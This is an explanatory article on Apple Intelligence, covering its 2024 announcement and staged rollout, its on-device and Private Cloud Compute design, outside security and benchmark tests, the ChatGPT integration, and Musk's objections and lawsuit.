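# The announcement of Apple Intelligence at WWDC 2024 and its staged release

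## What Apple announced in June 2024

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for a group of generative AI features spread across many apps on the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple presented them on 10 June 2024 at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), the yearly event where it shows its next operating systems, and began releasing them that October. Some rewrite or summarize text, some make or edit pictures, and some act on requests in ordinary language. The most ambitious ones were meant to let Siri, Apple's voice assistant, search a user's mail and messages and act on what it found, and they did not reach users until September 2026.

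Siri launched in 2011 and had a poor reputation by 2024, although Apple said it received 1.5 billion voice requests a day. It took requests one at a time, could not follow a conversation and often misunderstood questions, according to a New York Times report that West Hawaii Today (2024) carried that May. Improving it was slow, partly because its code was old. John Burkey, an engineer who took on the job of improving Siri in 2014, said that even basic changes took weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Engineers Reportedly Working on ChatGPT-Like AI Despite Siri Design Flaws* (2023). Two days before the announcement, *Apple needs to bring Siri in from the cold* (Meyer, 2024) called the assistant "positively antiquated".

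The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have taken Apple by surprise. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed insiders who spoke to reporters, though their accounts agree. According to the Times, software chief Craig Federighi and AI chief John Giannandrea spent weeks testing ChatGPT, and in early 2023 Apple's top software executives decided that Siri needed rebuilding. Some at Apple feared that without its own AI the iPhone would become a "dumb brick". Bloomberg's Mark Gurman wrote in October 2023 that the AI boom had caught executives off guard, and BGR repeated an insider's phrase from his newsletter, "a pretty big miss internally". A later Bloomberg investigation, which Gurman co-wrote, found that Apple had not considered anything like Apple Intelligence before ChatGPT came out, according to the summary in Tom's Guide's *Apple's AI rollout has not gone very smoothly*.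 In public, chief executive Tim Cook said that Apple had worked on generative AI for years, but investors were losing patience with that answer, as Jones (2023) observed in *Tim Cook keeps giving the same answer about Apple’s generative AI plans*. On 1 February 2024, Cook told analysts that Apple would share details "later this year" and declined to be more specific, according to Axios' *Tim Cook says Apple will have AI news "later this year"* (2024). Four weeks later he told shareholders that Apple would "break new ground", according to Philippine News Agency's *Apple investing significantly to 'break new ground' in generative AI* (2024).

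### Writing, mail and notifications

Apple announced a set of features in June rather than a chatbot. Federighi argued in the keynote that existing chat tools had plenty of world knowledge but very little information about the person using them. Most of Apple's features therefore start from something the user already has, such as a draft, an inbox or a photo library. A small language model on the device handles many of the requests, and larger models on Apple's servers handle the harder ones.

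Writing Tools take text that the user has selected, in Mail, Notes, Pages or nearly any other app, and give it back changed. Apple (2024) described three functions in its press release:

- Rewrite returns different versions of a passage. The user can ask for a friendlier, more professional or more concise tone, or describe the change in words. Apple's example in the keynote was a party invitation in the form of a poem.
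- Proofread returns corrections to grammar, word choice and sentence structure, with explanations. The user accepts them singly or all at once.
- Summarize returns a paragraph, a list of key points, a table or a list.

These functions only work on existing text. For writing new text, Apple added an optional ChatGPT integration, which users access through another function, Compose.

In Mail, the inbox list shows a short summary of each message instead of its opening lines. Priority Messages puts urgent emails at the top, such as a boarding pass for the same afternoon. Smart Reply identifies the questions in an incoming email, offers answers to tap, and drafts a reply from the ones chosen. On the lock screen, a short AI-written summary can replace one or more notifications. Apple's demonstration reduced a busy group chat to the news that Savita had booked the house and Lia was arriving early.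 A setting called Reduce Interruptions lets through only the notifications that might need immediate attention. The Notes and Phone apps can now make recordings and then produce a transcript and a summary. The phone notifies everyone on a call when a recording starts.

On 11 June, Federighi, Giannandrea and marketing chief Greg Joswiak appeared on The Talk Show Live, a podcast that the writer John Gruber recorded in front of an audience. One of them said that summarization had once been an open research problem but was now "essentially solved", given guardrails and careful work. The machine-made transcript at Podcast Search does not identify the speaker. Apple (2024) was more guarded in an article about its models, conceding that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". This is a weakness for notifications, because the summary replaces the message and a user who trusts it may never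 open the original.

### Pictures

Image Playground creates images from suggested concepts (a theme, a costume, a place), a typed description or a person from the user's photo library. The user chooses an animation, illustration or sketch style, and previews appear within seconds. It runs entirely on the device, so people can make as many images as they like. In Messages, it also suggests concepts related to the conversation, such as the destination of a hike that friends are planning. A related tool in Notes, Image Wand, turns a rough sketch into a finished picture when the user circles it with an Apple Pencil. If the user circles an empty space, Image Wand creates a picture based on the surrounding notes.

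Genmoji generates a new emoji, along with some alternatives, from a description the user types. The user can base the emoji on a friend's face from the photo library. They can then place it inline in a message or send it as a sticker or reaction.

In the Photos app, a tool called Clean Up finds distracting objects in the background of a photograph and, when the user removes one, fills the gap with what might have been behind it. Users can also search their library in ordinary phrases ("Maya skateboarding in a tie-dye shirt"), or type a subject for a film and have the app choose the clips, order them into chapters and suggest music.

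Image Playground had no photorealistic style, and Apple did not explain why in the keynote or the press release. When Gruber asked the next day, Giannandrea answered, "You don't want to make it easy to make deepfakes." He added that a first version didn't need such a style because so many other tools offered it. The transcript doesn't identify the speaker, but The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks* names him. Federighi said that Apple wanted "no confusion" about whether an image was real. According to TechSpot, he later added that the underlying model could have made photorealistic pictures, but Apple had held it back. Clean Up was a harder case for Apple because it alters real photographs. Federighi said the company had debated it at length internally. Apple settled on marking the edit in the photo's metadata, the information stored with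 the file.

The programmer Simon Willison thought the three styles were a clever answer to some of the ethical objections to image generators, because a tool that cannot produce photorealistic images cannot produce deepfakes. The limit applied only to Apple's own model. Users could still get ChatGPT images through Compose in what Apple described as "a wide variety of styles". Giannandrea's "first version" hedge also proved accurate. In June 2026 Apple announced photorealistic images for Image Playground, each with a hidden SynthID watermark that identifies it as AI-generated, according to PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026). The watermark helps someone who checks the file, but it probably does little to prevent the confusion Federighi had been talking about, because someone who just glances at the picture won't see it.

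### The two sets of Siri promises

Kelsey Peterson, who presented Siri in the keynote, grouped its new features by when they would be available. The changes to the interface and to conversation would be available as soon as a user started with Apple Intelligence. Siri had a new look, with a light that glowed around the edge of the screen, and users could type to it after double-tapping the bottom of the display. It could also follow corrections. When Peterson asked for the weather at Muir Beach and then corrected herself to Muir Woods, Siri gave the forecast for Muir Woods. She then asked for a calendar entry for a hike "there", and Siri interpreted "there" as Muir Woods. Siri could also explain how to use the device, even if the user did not know a feature's name. Apple's press release described all of these features in the present tense.

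Three further abilities, which together make up personalized Siri, were to follow "over the course of the next year". For these, Apple's wording in the press release depends on where one looks:

| Ability | One of Apple's examples | Main text | Photo caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the screen | "Add this address to his contact card" | "will be able to understand and take action" | "makes it easy to perform an action" |
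| Acting within and across apps | "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia" | "will be able to take hundreds of new actions" | "can now take hundreds of new actions" |
| Using personal context | "When is Mom's flight landing?" | "will be able to deliver intelligence" | "is able to deliver intelligence" |

A careful reader could tell that these abilities were still to come, but someone skimming the pictures would have concluded that they were ready. In the paragraph on availability, Apple wrote only that "some features" would come over the next year, without naming them. The keynote was clearer, because Peterson explicitly distinguished what was ready from what was still to come, but her main demonstration made this less clear. She introduced it as something Siri was going to be able to do, then narrated it in the present tense as if it were working in front of her.

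That demonstration is the best guide to what Apple was promising. Peterson asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri took the flight details from an email and checked them against live flight tracking. She asked about their lunch plan, and Siri found a reservation her mother had mentioned in a text. Then she asked how long it would take to get there from the airport. In another example, Siri would find a photo of the user's driver's license, read the number and type it into a form.

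Two pieces of software were supposed to make this possible. The first is a semantic index, which organizes the user's messages, mail, photos, files and calendar entries by meaning as well as by keyword. When a request comes in, the system looks up the relevant items in the index and passes them to the language model. The second is App Intents, a framework in which developers define the actions in their apps that Siri can call. To answer the question about the flight, the model has to determine that it needs a flight, find the right one among everything the user has received, and get its current arrival time. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. This is much harder than rewriting a paragraph, where the user can see the result and reject it.

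### Who could use it

Apple said Apple Intelligence would be free and would arrive in beta that fall as part of iOS 18, iPadOS 18 and macOS Sequoia. At first, it would work only with the device and Siri both set to U.S. English. The remaining features and more languages and platforms would come over the following year. Users needed an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max, or an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later. The standard iPhone 15 did not qualify, although Smith (2024), in *The biggest announcements from Apple’s most important event of the year*, told readers that any iPhone 15 would work.

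This meant that nearly every iPhone then in use could not run Apple Intelligence, including models less than a year old. On Gruber's stage, Giannandrea said the reason was speed. Running a large language model takes a lot of computation, and although an old phone could do it in theory, "it would be so slow that it would not be useful", Gizmodo quoted him as saying. The chip in the iPhone 15 Pro has a neural engine, the part that handles AI calculations, with about twice the capacity of that in the regular iPhone 15. Gruber asked whether the cutoff was a scheme to sell new iPhones. Joswiak said no, and that if it were, Apple would have been smart enough to restrict the feature to recent iPads and Macs too.

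Speed may not have been the deciding factor in which devices could run Apple Intelligence, which supported M1 Macs dating back to 2020. Apple executives agreed that memory was one factor, and every compatible device had at least 8 GB, as noted in PhoneArena's *Apple explains why Apple Intelligence is limited to the newest iPhone*. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo also attributed the exclusion of older iPhones to the memory that the on-device model needs. Some other new machine-learning features, such as the handwriting and math tools, do not depend on these large models, and Apple offered them on a much wider range of devices.

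### The standard Apple set for itself

In February, Apple's shareholders had voted down a proposal for a report on AI and ethics, as told in 9to5Mac's *Apple will ‘break new ground’ in generative AI this year*. In June, Apple included four Responsible AI principles in its article about the models. In brief:

1. Empower users: build tools for specific needs, and respect how people choose to use them.
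2. Represent users: portray people around the world authentically, and work to avoid stereotypes and systemic bias.
3. Design with care: look for possible misuse and harm at every stage, and keep improving the tools with the help of user feedback.
4. Protect privacy: rely on processing on the device and on secure servers, and do not train the foundation models on users' private data or interactions.

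Apple's promise about training data is specific enough to be clearly kept or broken. The others are matters of judgment and can conflict. On stage with Gruber, the executives discussed a user who writes a story full of crimes and asks Writing Tools to make it more professional. A model that refuses because the topic is harmful is no use to a novelist or to someone writing to protest the harm. Apple's position was that its tools should not introduce or amplify harm but should still work on what the user has written. The executives said ethicists had taken part in these discussions and admitted they were still looking for the right balance.

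The four principles do not include accuracy; the closest is the promise to look for potential harm. When accuracy came up at a session after the keynote, Giannandrea said that Apple had planned the functions so that the known weaknesses of AI would not come into play, according to heise online's *Apple Intelligence*. Federighi compared the approach to not letting a teenager fly a big plane. Apple thus relied largely on its choice of tasks as a safeguard, and it had judged summarizing other people's messages safe enough to include.

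## How requests are divided between the device and Apple's servers

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the 2024 release's on-device model as about 3 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Requests that need a larger model go to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a server system that Apple designed to answer them without keeping the user's data or showing it to Apple.

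### Fitting a language model on a phone

Memory is the main obstacle to running the model on a phone. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, 3 billion weights take up about 6 GB. The iPhone 15 Pro has 8 GB, which the model has to share with the operating system and any open apps. Apple compressed the weights to an average of 3.7 bits each, reducing the total to about 1.4 GB.

The compression works much like reducing the number of colors in an image. The phone stores each weight as a short code that points to an entry in a small table of permitted values. A 4-bit code can point to 16 values and a 2-bit code to four. Apple mixed the two, and the average of 3.7 bits per weight implies that about 85% of the weights had 4-bit codes. This rounding introduces errors, so Apple trained a small set of extra weights to correct for them, and reported that the compressed model was then as accurate as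 the original.

Apple used the same technique to fit the model to particular tasks. These small sets of extra weights are called adapters. The phone loads a different one for proofreading than for summarizing an email, while the shared model stays the same. Adapters can be small because they don't store a separate change for every weight. Suppose one layer of the model has a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, or 4 million. An adapter can adjust the whole grid by multiplying two thin grids, 2,000 by 16 and 16 by 2,000, which contain only 64,000 numbers in total. Apple's adapters typically took up tens of megabytes each, whereas a separate model for each task would have needed another 1.4 GB.

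Apple also published speeds for the iPhone 15 Pro. The model took about 0.6 milliseconds to read each token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one) and wrote 30 tokens a second. At those speeds, summarizing a 1,000-token text in 150 tokens takes 5.6 seconds, with 0.6 seconds for reading and 5 for writing. The model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, so the length of the answer affects the total time much more than the length of the text. Apple measured these speeds before adding a technique that makes writing faster, so users probably waited somewhat less.

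### Which features used the servers

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested Apple's features on macOS 15.4 to see which of them contacted PCC:

| | Ran on the Mac | Used PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools | Proofread, Rewrite, and the friendly, professional and concise tones | Summarize, key points, lists, tables, and changes the user describes in words |
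| Mail | Automatic previews in the inbox | Summaries of a message, Smart Reply |
| Pictures | Image Playground, Genmoji, Clean Up | None |

The Mac handled most rewriting itself and sent most summarizing to the server. It produced the summaries in inbox previews locally, perhaps because they are so short. Dittmar and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that all of a user's emails go to PCC once Apple Intelligence is on, but this contradicts their own table, which lists the previews as local. The table is probably more reliable because it records the tests feature by feature.

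Apple described its adapters for summarizing emails, messages and notifications as additions to the compressed model, which suggests that the phone generated those summaries itself.

The operating system decides in the background where a request goes. Dittmar and colleagues found that it did not show users where their requests went and had no setting for using only the local models. Within the same set of tools, Rewrite kept text on the Mac while Summarize sent it to a data center.

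### The path of a request

In iMessage, Apple uses end-to-end encryption, which means that its servers only pass along data they cannot read. That doesn't work for a language model, because the server has to read the request in order to answer it. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, its security engineers set out how they tried to keep everyone else from reading it, including Apple's own staff. A request takes these steps:

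1. The device asks for available servers. A load balancer, which spreads the work across the data center, suggests a small group. It has no information about who is asking, so it cannot steer a particular person toward a particular server.
2. The device checks the attestation of each server, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. It accepts only software that appears in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry from that log without detection.
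3. The device encrypts the request so that only the chosen servers can read it. It adds a single-use credential, which shows that the device may use PCC but not whose device it is.
4. The request travels through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the device's internet address but cannot read the request. PCC can read the request but does not see the address.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and sends back the answer. It then deletes the data. The server also replaces its disk encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

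The separation in step 4 holds only as long as Apple and the relay company do not compare records. It also does not hide the content of the request. If a user asks for a summary of a letter with their name and address at the top, the server reads both.

Apple set five requirements for the system:

- Stateless computation: PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterward, even in logs.
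- Enforceable guarantees: the technology itself has to uphold the promises, without relying on company policy.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's engineers have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker who wants one person's data has to attempt a broad attack on PCC, which Apple is more likely to notice.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running that same software.

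Unusually for a cloud service, Apple promised to publish the software for every version of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) it put into use, along with tools for running a copy of a PCC server on a Mac. It also promised to release some of the source code and to pay researchers who found serious flaws.

### Outside checks of PCC

Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a security firm's review from the week of the announcement, was mostly positive. The firm had only Apple's description to go on. It thought the design was excellent as conventional security and went further than most other cloud AI services. Its reservations were about what the design could not rule out:

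- The server has to decrypt the data. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are still too slow for large language models.
- Apple controls the keys behind the attestation, so a user who relies on the proof is still relying on Apple.
- Apple's own chips had had less testing for AI work than Nvidia's. Its M2 still had a flaw that let an attacker on the same machine read the output of someone else's language model, although non-targetability would make it harder to get onto the same machine as a chosen victim.
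- A model retains traces of its training data. If Apple ever trained models on PCC, the promise to keep nothing would probably fail.

Apple's promise not to train on users' data is hard for anyone outside the company to confirm. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of PCC to test whether attestation would be enough. Their test case was a service that sends raw photographs to PCC to certify that a camera took them. Two versions of the server program processed 27 photographs and returned identical pictures. Both versions were in the approved log and passed the device's checks, but one secretly kept about 48 KB of data of the kind used to train a model. From this data, the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the small image that the program had processed.

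Husain and Nguyen ran this on their own test bed and do not claim that Apple does the same. They argue that attestation identifies a program without showing what the program does with the data. Somebody still has to inspect the program, which is possible with the software Apple publishes, but not easy. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple has released only part of the source code, and researchers cannot rebuild the finished software from it to check that the two match. Users therefore still have to trust Apple for part of its privacy promise.

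Dittmar and colleagues also examined the software on the user's side. They confirmed that Apple's devices follow the PCC protocol, and they saw no sign that earlier requests affected later answers. This is consistent with the servers deleting the data, although a server could also keep data without using it. The servers checked credentials less strictly than Apple's documentation described, and the design could in principle reveal which requests came from the same device. Only the server processing a request receives everything needed to make that link, which limits the risk. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. The possible link between requests seems the more important finding for privacy, because the loose checks mostly concern who may use PCC.

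Apple has invited people to look for flaws in PCC, and Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reported that a researcher had earned a $150,000 bounty for one in its server software. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares PCC servers for use.

### Tests of quality and safety

Apple published its first test results alongside the models in 2024. Human graders scored 750 summaries for each of three uses, rating each summary on five dimensions. A summary counted as good only if it did well on all five, and as poor if it failed on any one. Apple concluded that its on-device model with adapters wrote better summaries overall than a comparable model. It had trained the adapters on summaries written by larger server models, after filtering out the weaker summaries.

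Apple also tested the summarization adapter on targeted adversarial examples, and in over 99% of them it did not amplify sensitive content. The test measured whether a summary made sensitive material worse, so a false but inoffensive summary could pass. Because the examples were deliberately difficult, the figure also doesn't measure how often ordinary notifications would go wrong. A separate test of the general models covered factuality, harmful content and sensitive topics, and Apple's models had lower violation rates than the competitors it chose. But that test also used adversarial prompts, and Apple acknowledged the limits of its safety benchmark. Apple's article gave no figure for how often a summary would contain a false statement about the message it replaced.

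Dittmar and colleagues independently tested the server model between December 2025 and early March 2026 using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on its second generation of models, gives the server model a score of 80.2%. The researchers first put five solved examples before each question, as Apple had done in 2024, and the model scored noticeably below Apple's published results. When they let it reason step by step without examples, it scored between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025. They suspect that differences in setup explain most of the gap, and Apple had not said how it prompted the model in 2025, so the results aren't good evidence that Apple inflated its numbers.

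The best models were further ahead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 16.7% to 22.8% ahead of the researchers' results, and Apple's model fell further behind on a harder version of the exam. On some questions it kept repeating its reasoning and stopped without answering, typically after about 22 seconds. This would have mattered more in a chatbot. Apple mostly used the model to summarize and reply, and an exam is a poor measure of how well it did that.

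To test for racial bias, the researchers also gave the model job applications that were identical except for the applicants' names. The model declined to choose between them. When the researchers forced a choice, it always picked the first application, whatever the name. These choices would be of little use to a recruiter, but they showed no preference for any group of names.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

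In 2025 Apple compressed the on-device model further, to 2 bits per weight, so that 3 billion weights would take up only about 0.75 GB. Each weight could now have only one of four values, so Apple simulated the rounding during training to let the model adjust to it. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, compression still lowered the model's MMLU score from 67.8 to 64.4 and its instruction-following score from 85.1 to 82.3. The server model, at about 3.6 bits per weight, lost less than a point on MMLU and gained slightly on instruction following. Apple had more reason to accept the loss on phones, where memory is scarce.

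The third generation followed in June 2026. Apple announced five models, which it had built in collaboration with Google:

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Device | Text and image understanding, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | More powerful devices | Expressive voices, dictation and other tasks, with 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Most server requests |
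| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Creating and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

The division between device and server has shifted in both directions. The original Image Playground ran entirely on the device, but the new one relies on a server model. Meanwhile, a much larger language model, with 20 billion parameters, has moved onto the device. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists Macs and the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air among the devices for this model.

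Even at 2 bits per parameter, 20 billion parameters would take up 5 GB, too much to keep in a phone's working memory alongside everything else. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, where the phone also stores apps and photos, and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Other models of this type select a new set of parameters for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that. Apple's model selects a set when it processes the prompt, loads it into memory, and changes it only occasionally while generating a response.

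Apple mostly compared the new models with its own older ones. In-house graders preferred AFM 3 Core's text on 45.6% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 23.3%, with no preference on the rest. They preferred the new server model on 64.7% of prompts and the older one on 8.7%. These are large gains, but they don't show how the models compare with Google's or OpenAI's. Apple promised updated benchmarks in a technical report later that summer.

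Apple's executives downplayed Google's role. "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers," Federighi said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). That does not rule out substantial help from Google. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had trained four of the models on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This means those four models learned partly from Gemini's answers. He described the fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, only as similar in quality to Gemini's frontier models, so its origins are less clear.

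Google also provides the data centers for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia chips. This was the first time Apple had extended PCC beyond its own data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the same five requirements apply and that Apple devices will trust only PCC software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent manufacturers has to attest to the software. That makes it harder for one compromised supplier to compromise the check, but as Husain and Nguyen note, users now have to trust more companies. The protections were also incomplete at first, and Apple said that the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer preview.

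Software on the device, called the System Orchestrator, still chooses where each request goes, based on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. Federighi described the orchestrator as key to the privacy of the whole system. MacRumors reported in October 2026 that macOS 27 had removed the single switch for turning off all of Apple Intelligence. Some Mac owners instead use RemoveMacAI, an open-source tool that disables the features and deletes the downloaded models, freeing more than 12 GB of storage.

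## The ChatGPT link, Musk's threat and the wider reaction

Willison (2024), in *Introducing Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models*, described Apple's server model as comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in 2022. For users who wanted a more capable model, Apple added an optional link to ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. Requests sent through this link go to OpenAI's servers, where PCC's protections do not apply.

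### How the link works

As Apple announced it, a question to Siri could reach ChatGPT in four steps:

1. Siri determines that ChatGPT could help with the question.
2. Siri asks the user for permission to send it, along with any document or photo that goes with it.
3. If the user agrees, the request goes to OpenAI with the user's IP address hidden.
4. Siri shows ChatGPT's answer directly, so the user doesn't have to switch apps.

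Users could use ChatGPT for free without an account, in which case OpenAI was not to store their requests. ChatGPT subscribers could connect their accounts to get their paid features, but ChatGPT's data-use policies then applied. Hiding the IP address also protected these users much less, because their accounts identified them.

The permission prompt lets the user decide whether a particular request goes to OpenAI, but not what happens to it afterward. Apple announced nothing like PCC's attestation for OpenAI's servers, so users have to rely on company policy, a reliance Apple had designed PCC to avoid. OpenAI published the same pledge as Apple, in nearly the same words. Users can hold OpenAI to that public commitment, but they can't check whether OpenAI keeps it.

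### Musk's posts of 10 June 2024

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns the social network X, responded on X the same day. *Elon Musk says he’ll lock iPhones in an electromagnetic cage* (Pringle, 2024) quoted the posts in full. Musk wrote that he would ban Apple devices at his companies if Apple integrated OpenAI "at the OS level", which he called "an unacceptable security violation". Visitors would have to hand over their Apple devices at the door, and these would be kept in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals.

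Axios' *Musk threatens to ban employees from using iPhones* pointed out that it was unclear what Musk meant by "the OS level". Siri and Writing Tools are parts of the operating system, so in that sense Apple had done what he described. But the phrase also suggests that ChatGPT could access data on the device on its own, which Apple's design did not allow. ChatGPT would receive only what the user agreed to send. A Faraday cage would stop a visitor's iPhone from contacting OpenAI, but it would do the same for any phone with a ChatGPT app or a web browser.

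Employers had reason to worry, because the employee, not the company, answers the permission prompt. An engineer could with one tap approve sending a confidential document to OpenAI. But the same engineer could also upload it through ChatGPT's website from an Android phone, so banning only Apple devices would not have achieved much.

Musk also called it "patently absurd" that Apple wasn't smart enough to make its own AI but could somehow ensure that OpenAI would protect users' privacy. The first half was wrong because Apple had trained its own models and used them for most of the features it announced. Users of X attached a correction to the post. Fox Business' *Elon Musk blasts Apple’s approach to AI* reports that the correction described ChatGPT as an additional feature, limited to Siri and Writing Tools, that would require the user's permission for every use.

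The second half of Musk's criticism, that Apple had "no clue what's actually going on" once OpenAI had the data, is better supported but exaggerated. OpenAI had publicly committed to not storing requests, though Apple had described no way to verify this. Anyone who uses ChatGPT directly has to trust OpenAI in the same way and also reveals their IP address. So for someone without a connected account, Apple's link was probably a little more private than ChatGPT's own website and considerably less private than PCC.

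Musk's last objection was that "Nobody actually reads the terms and conditions." This is weaker against a prompt that shows users a simple question at the moment of sending, but it is a fair point about connected accounts, where privacy depends on a policy that few people are likely to have read.

Musk had a commercial interest in the matter. His company xAI makes Grok, a competitor to ChatGPT, and had just raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and sued it in March 2024. When a user on X asked for a Grok phone, he replied that "we might need to do that" if Apple went ahead with the integration. Axios wrote that Tesla's own privacy record was imperfect, citing a Reuters report that its employees had spied on customers through their cars' cameras. This doesn't make his criticism of the link wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims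 against the design.

There appears to be no report that Musk imposed the ban, even after Apple released the ChatGPT link in iOS 18.2. Axios had noted when Musk made the threat that he often doesn't follow through on threats.

### The press, investors and training data

The threat got a lot of attention anyway. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Tweeted a Thing* counted roughly 100 articles about the posts on Google News within 18 hours, most of them nearly identical, about something that "Probably Won't Happen". One headline blamed Musk for a fall in Apple's share price, but 404 Media pointed out that the shares had dipped only briefly in after-hours trading on 10 June and were up "by a lot" on 11 June. Musk's threat evidently didn't alarm investors. The rise is weaker evidence of what they thought of the ChatGPT link, because they were reacting to everything Apple had announced.

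The technical design went over well with developers. Willison was most interested in the adapters. He quoted the machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain, who thought Apple's talk was probably the best existing advertisement for fine-tuning (further training a model for a particular task).

Willison had hoped that Apple might avoid training on unlicensed material scraped from the web, "but sadly not". Apple had used licensed data together with publicly available text collected by its web crawler, AppleBot. It had not said how it trained its image model. Willison hoped that it had used only licensed pictures, since Apple had made a deal with the stock-photo company Shutterstock a few months earlier.

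Apple responded to this kind of criticism by saying that publishers could opt out of having their pages used for training. Its promise about users' private data protects its customers, but the complaints about scraping come from writers and publishers, who may not be customers. For them, the opt-out is a real but limited concession, because publishers have to know about the crawler and act to stop it, and opting out can't easily undo the training of a model that has already learned from a page. The opt-out would not satisfy someone who thinks training requires permission, because Apple treated silence as consent.

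### From a security complaint to a competition complaint

In August 2025 Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They sought billions of dollars and accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. They argued that the ChatGPT deal had strengthened OpenAI's position and limited competition from other chatbots.

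In 2024, Musk objected that the iPhone gave ChatGPT too much access, whereas the complaint in the lawsuit was that rival chatbots did not have the same access. A person could consistently believe both, but the remedies conflict. Removing ChatGPT from Siri would have dealt with the security complaint. Adding Grok on equal terms would go a long way toward dealing with the competition complaint, but it would also send some users' requests to another company whose promises they can't check.

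Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement had never been exclusive, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims* (Constantin, 2026). But ChatGPT was still the only chatbot that Siri offered in June 2026, two years after the announcement. A contract that permits competitors is of little use to them until Apple adds one to Siri. No court had ruled on whether this breaks antitrust law when Musk's companies settled with Apple.

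Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. He cautioned that this was not a judgment on the merits and that he would consider disputed facts later, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025). The two sides then spent months fighting over evidence. According to the timeline in Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, the court refused to make OpenAI hand over its source code. The judge also refused X Corp's request to make Tim Cook a custodian, someone whose files a party has to search for evidence, but allowed it for Apple's head of software.

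On 14 September 2026, X Corp and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, dropped their claims against Apple. Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reported that the judge dismissed the claims with prejudice, which means the companies cannot bring them again. The filing did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apple made any concessions. The dismissal is not evidence of who was right.

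The claims against OpenAI continued. OpenAI demanded to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine what remained of the case. The judge ordered the parties to show it to him privately (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). The court then ruled that OpenAI could not see the settlement because it was not relevant to the claims against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). In October 2025 Pittman had put the case on a four-week trial docket beginning 19 October 2026 (MLex, *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements*, 2025). It is unclear whether the trial against OpenAI began on schedule.

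By this time Apple was also in a legal dispute with OpenAI, which it sued on 10 July 2026 for allegedly stealing trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*).

### The link in iOS 27

The ChatGPT link was still in use in mid-2026. Apple World Today (2026) wrote in June that Siri suggested ChatGPT for questions it could not handle, and that users could also ask for ChatGPT directly. *Siri shows contextual and “Siri AI” behaviour independently of Apple Intelligence activation*, a post on Apple's developer forum by a person testing an iOS 27 beta, describes Siri passing a request to ChatGPT with its original wording intact. This is one user's account of a test version, and Apple could have changed the feature before the September release.

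Apple may eventually let Siri work with chatbots other than ChatGPT. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report from March, described a planned iOS 27 option called Extensions. Users would install chatbot apps from the App Store and choose in Settings which ones Siri could use. Apple would have a reason to offer this, because it could earn money from chatbot subscriptions sold through the store. But Apple did not mention the option when it presented iOS 27 in June, an omission Tom's Guide regretted in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*.

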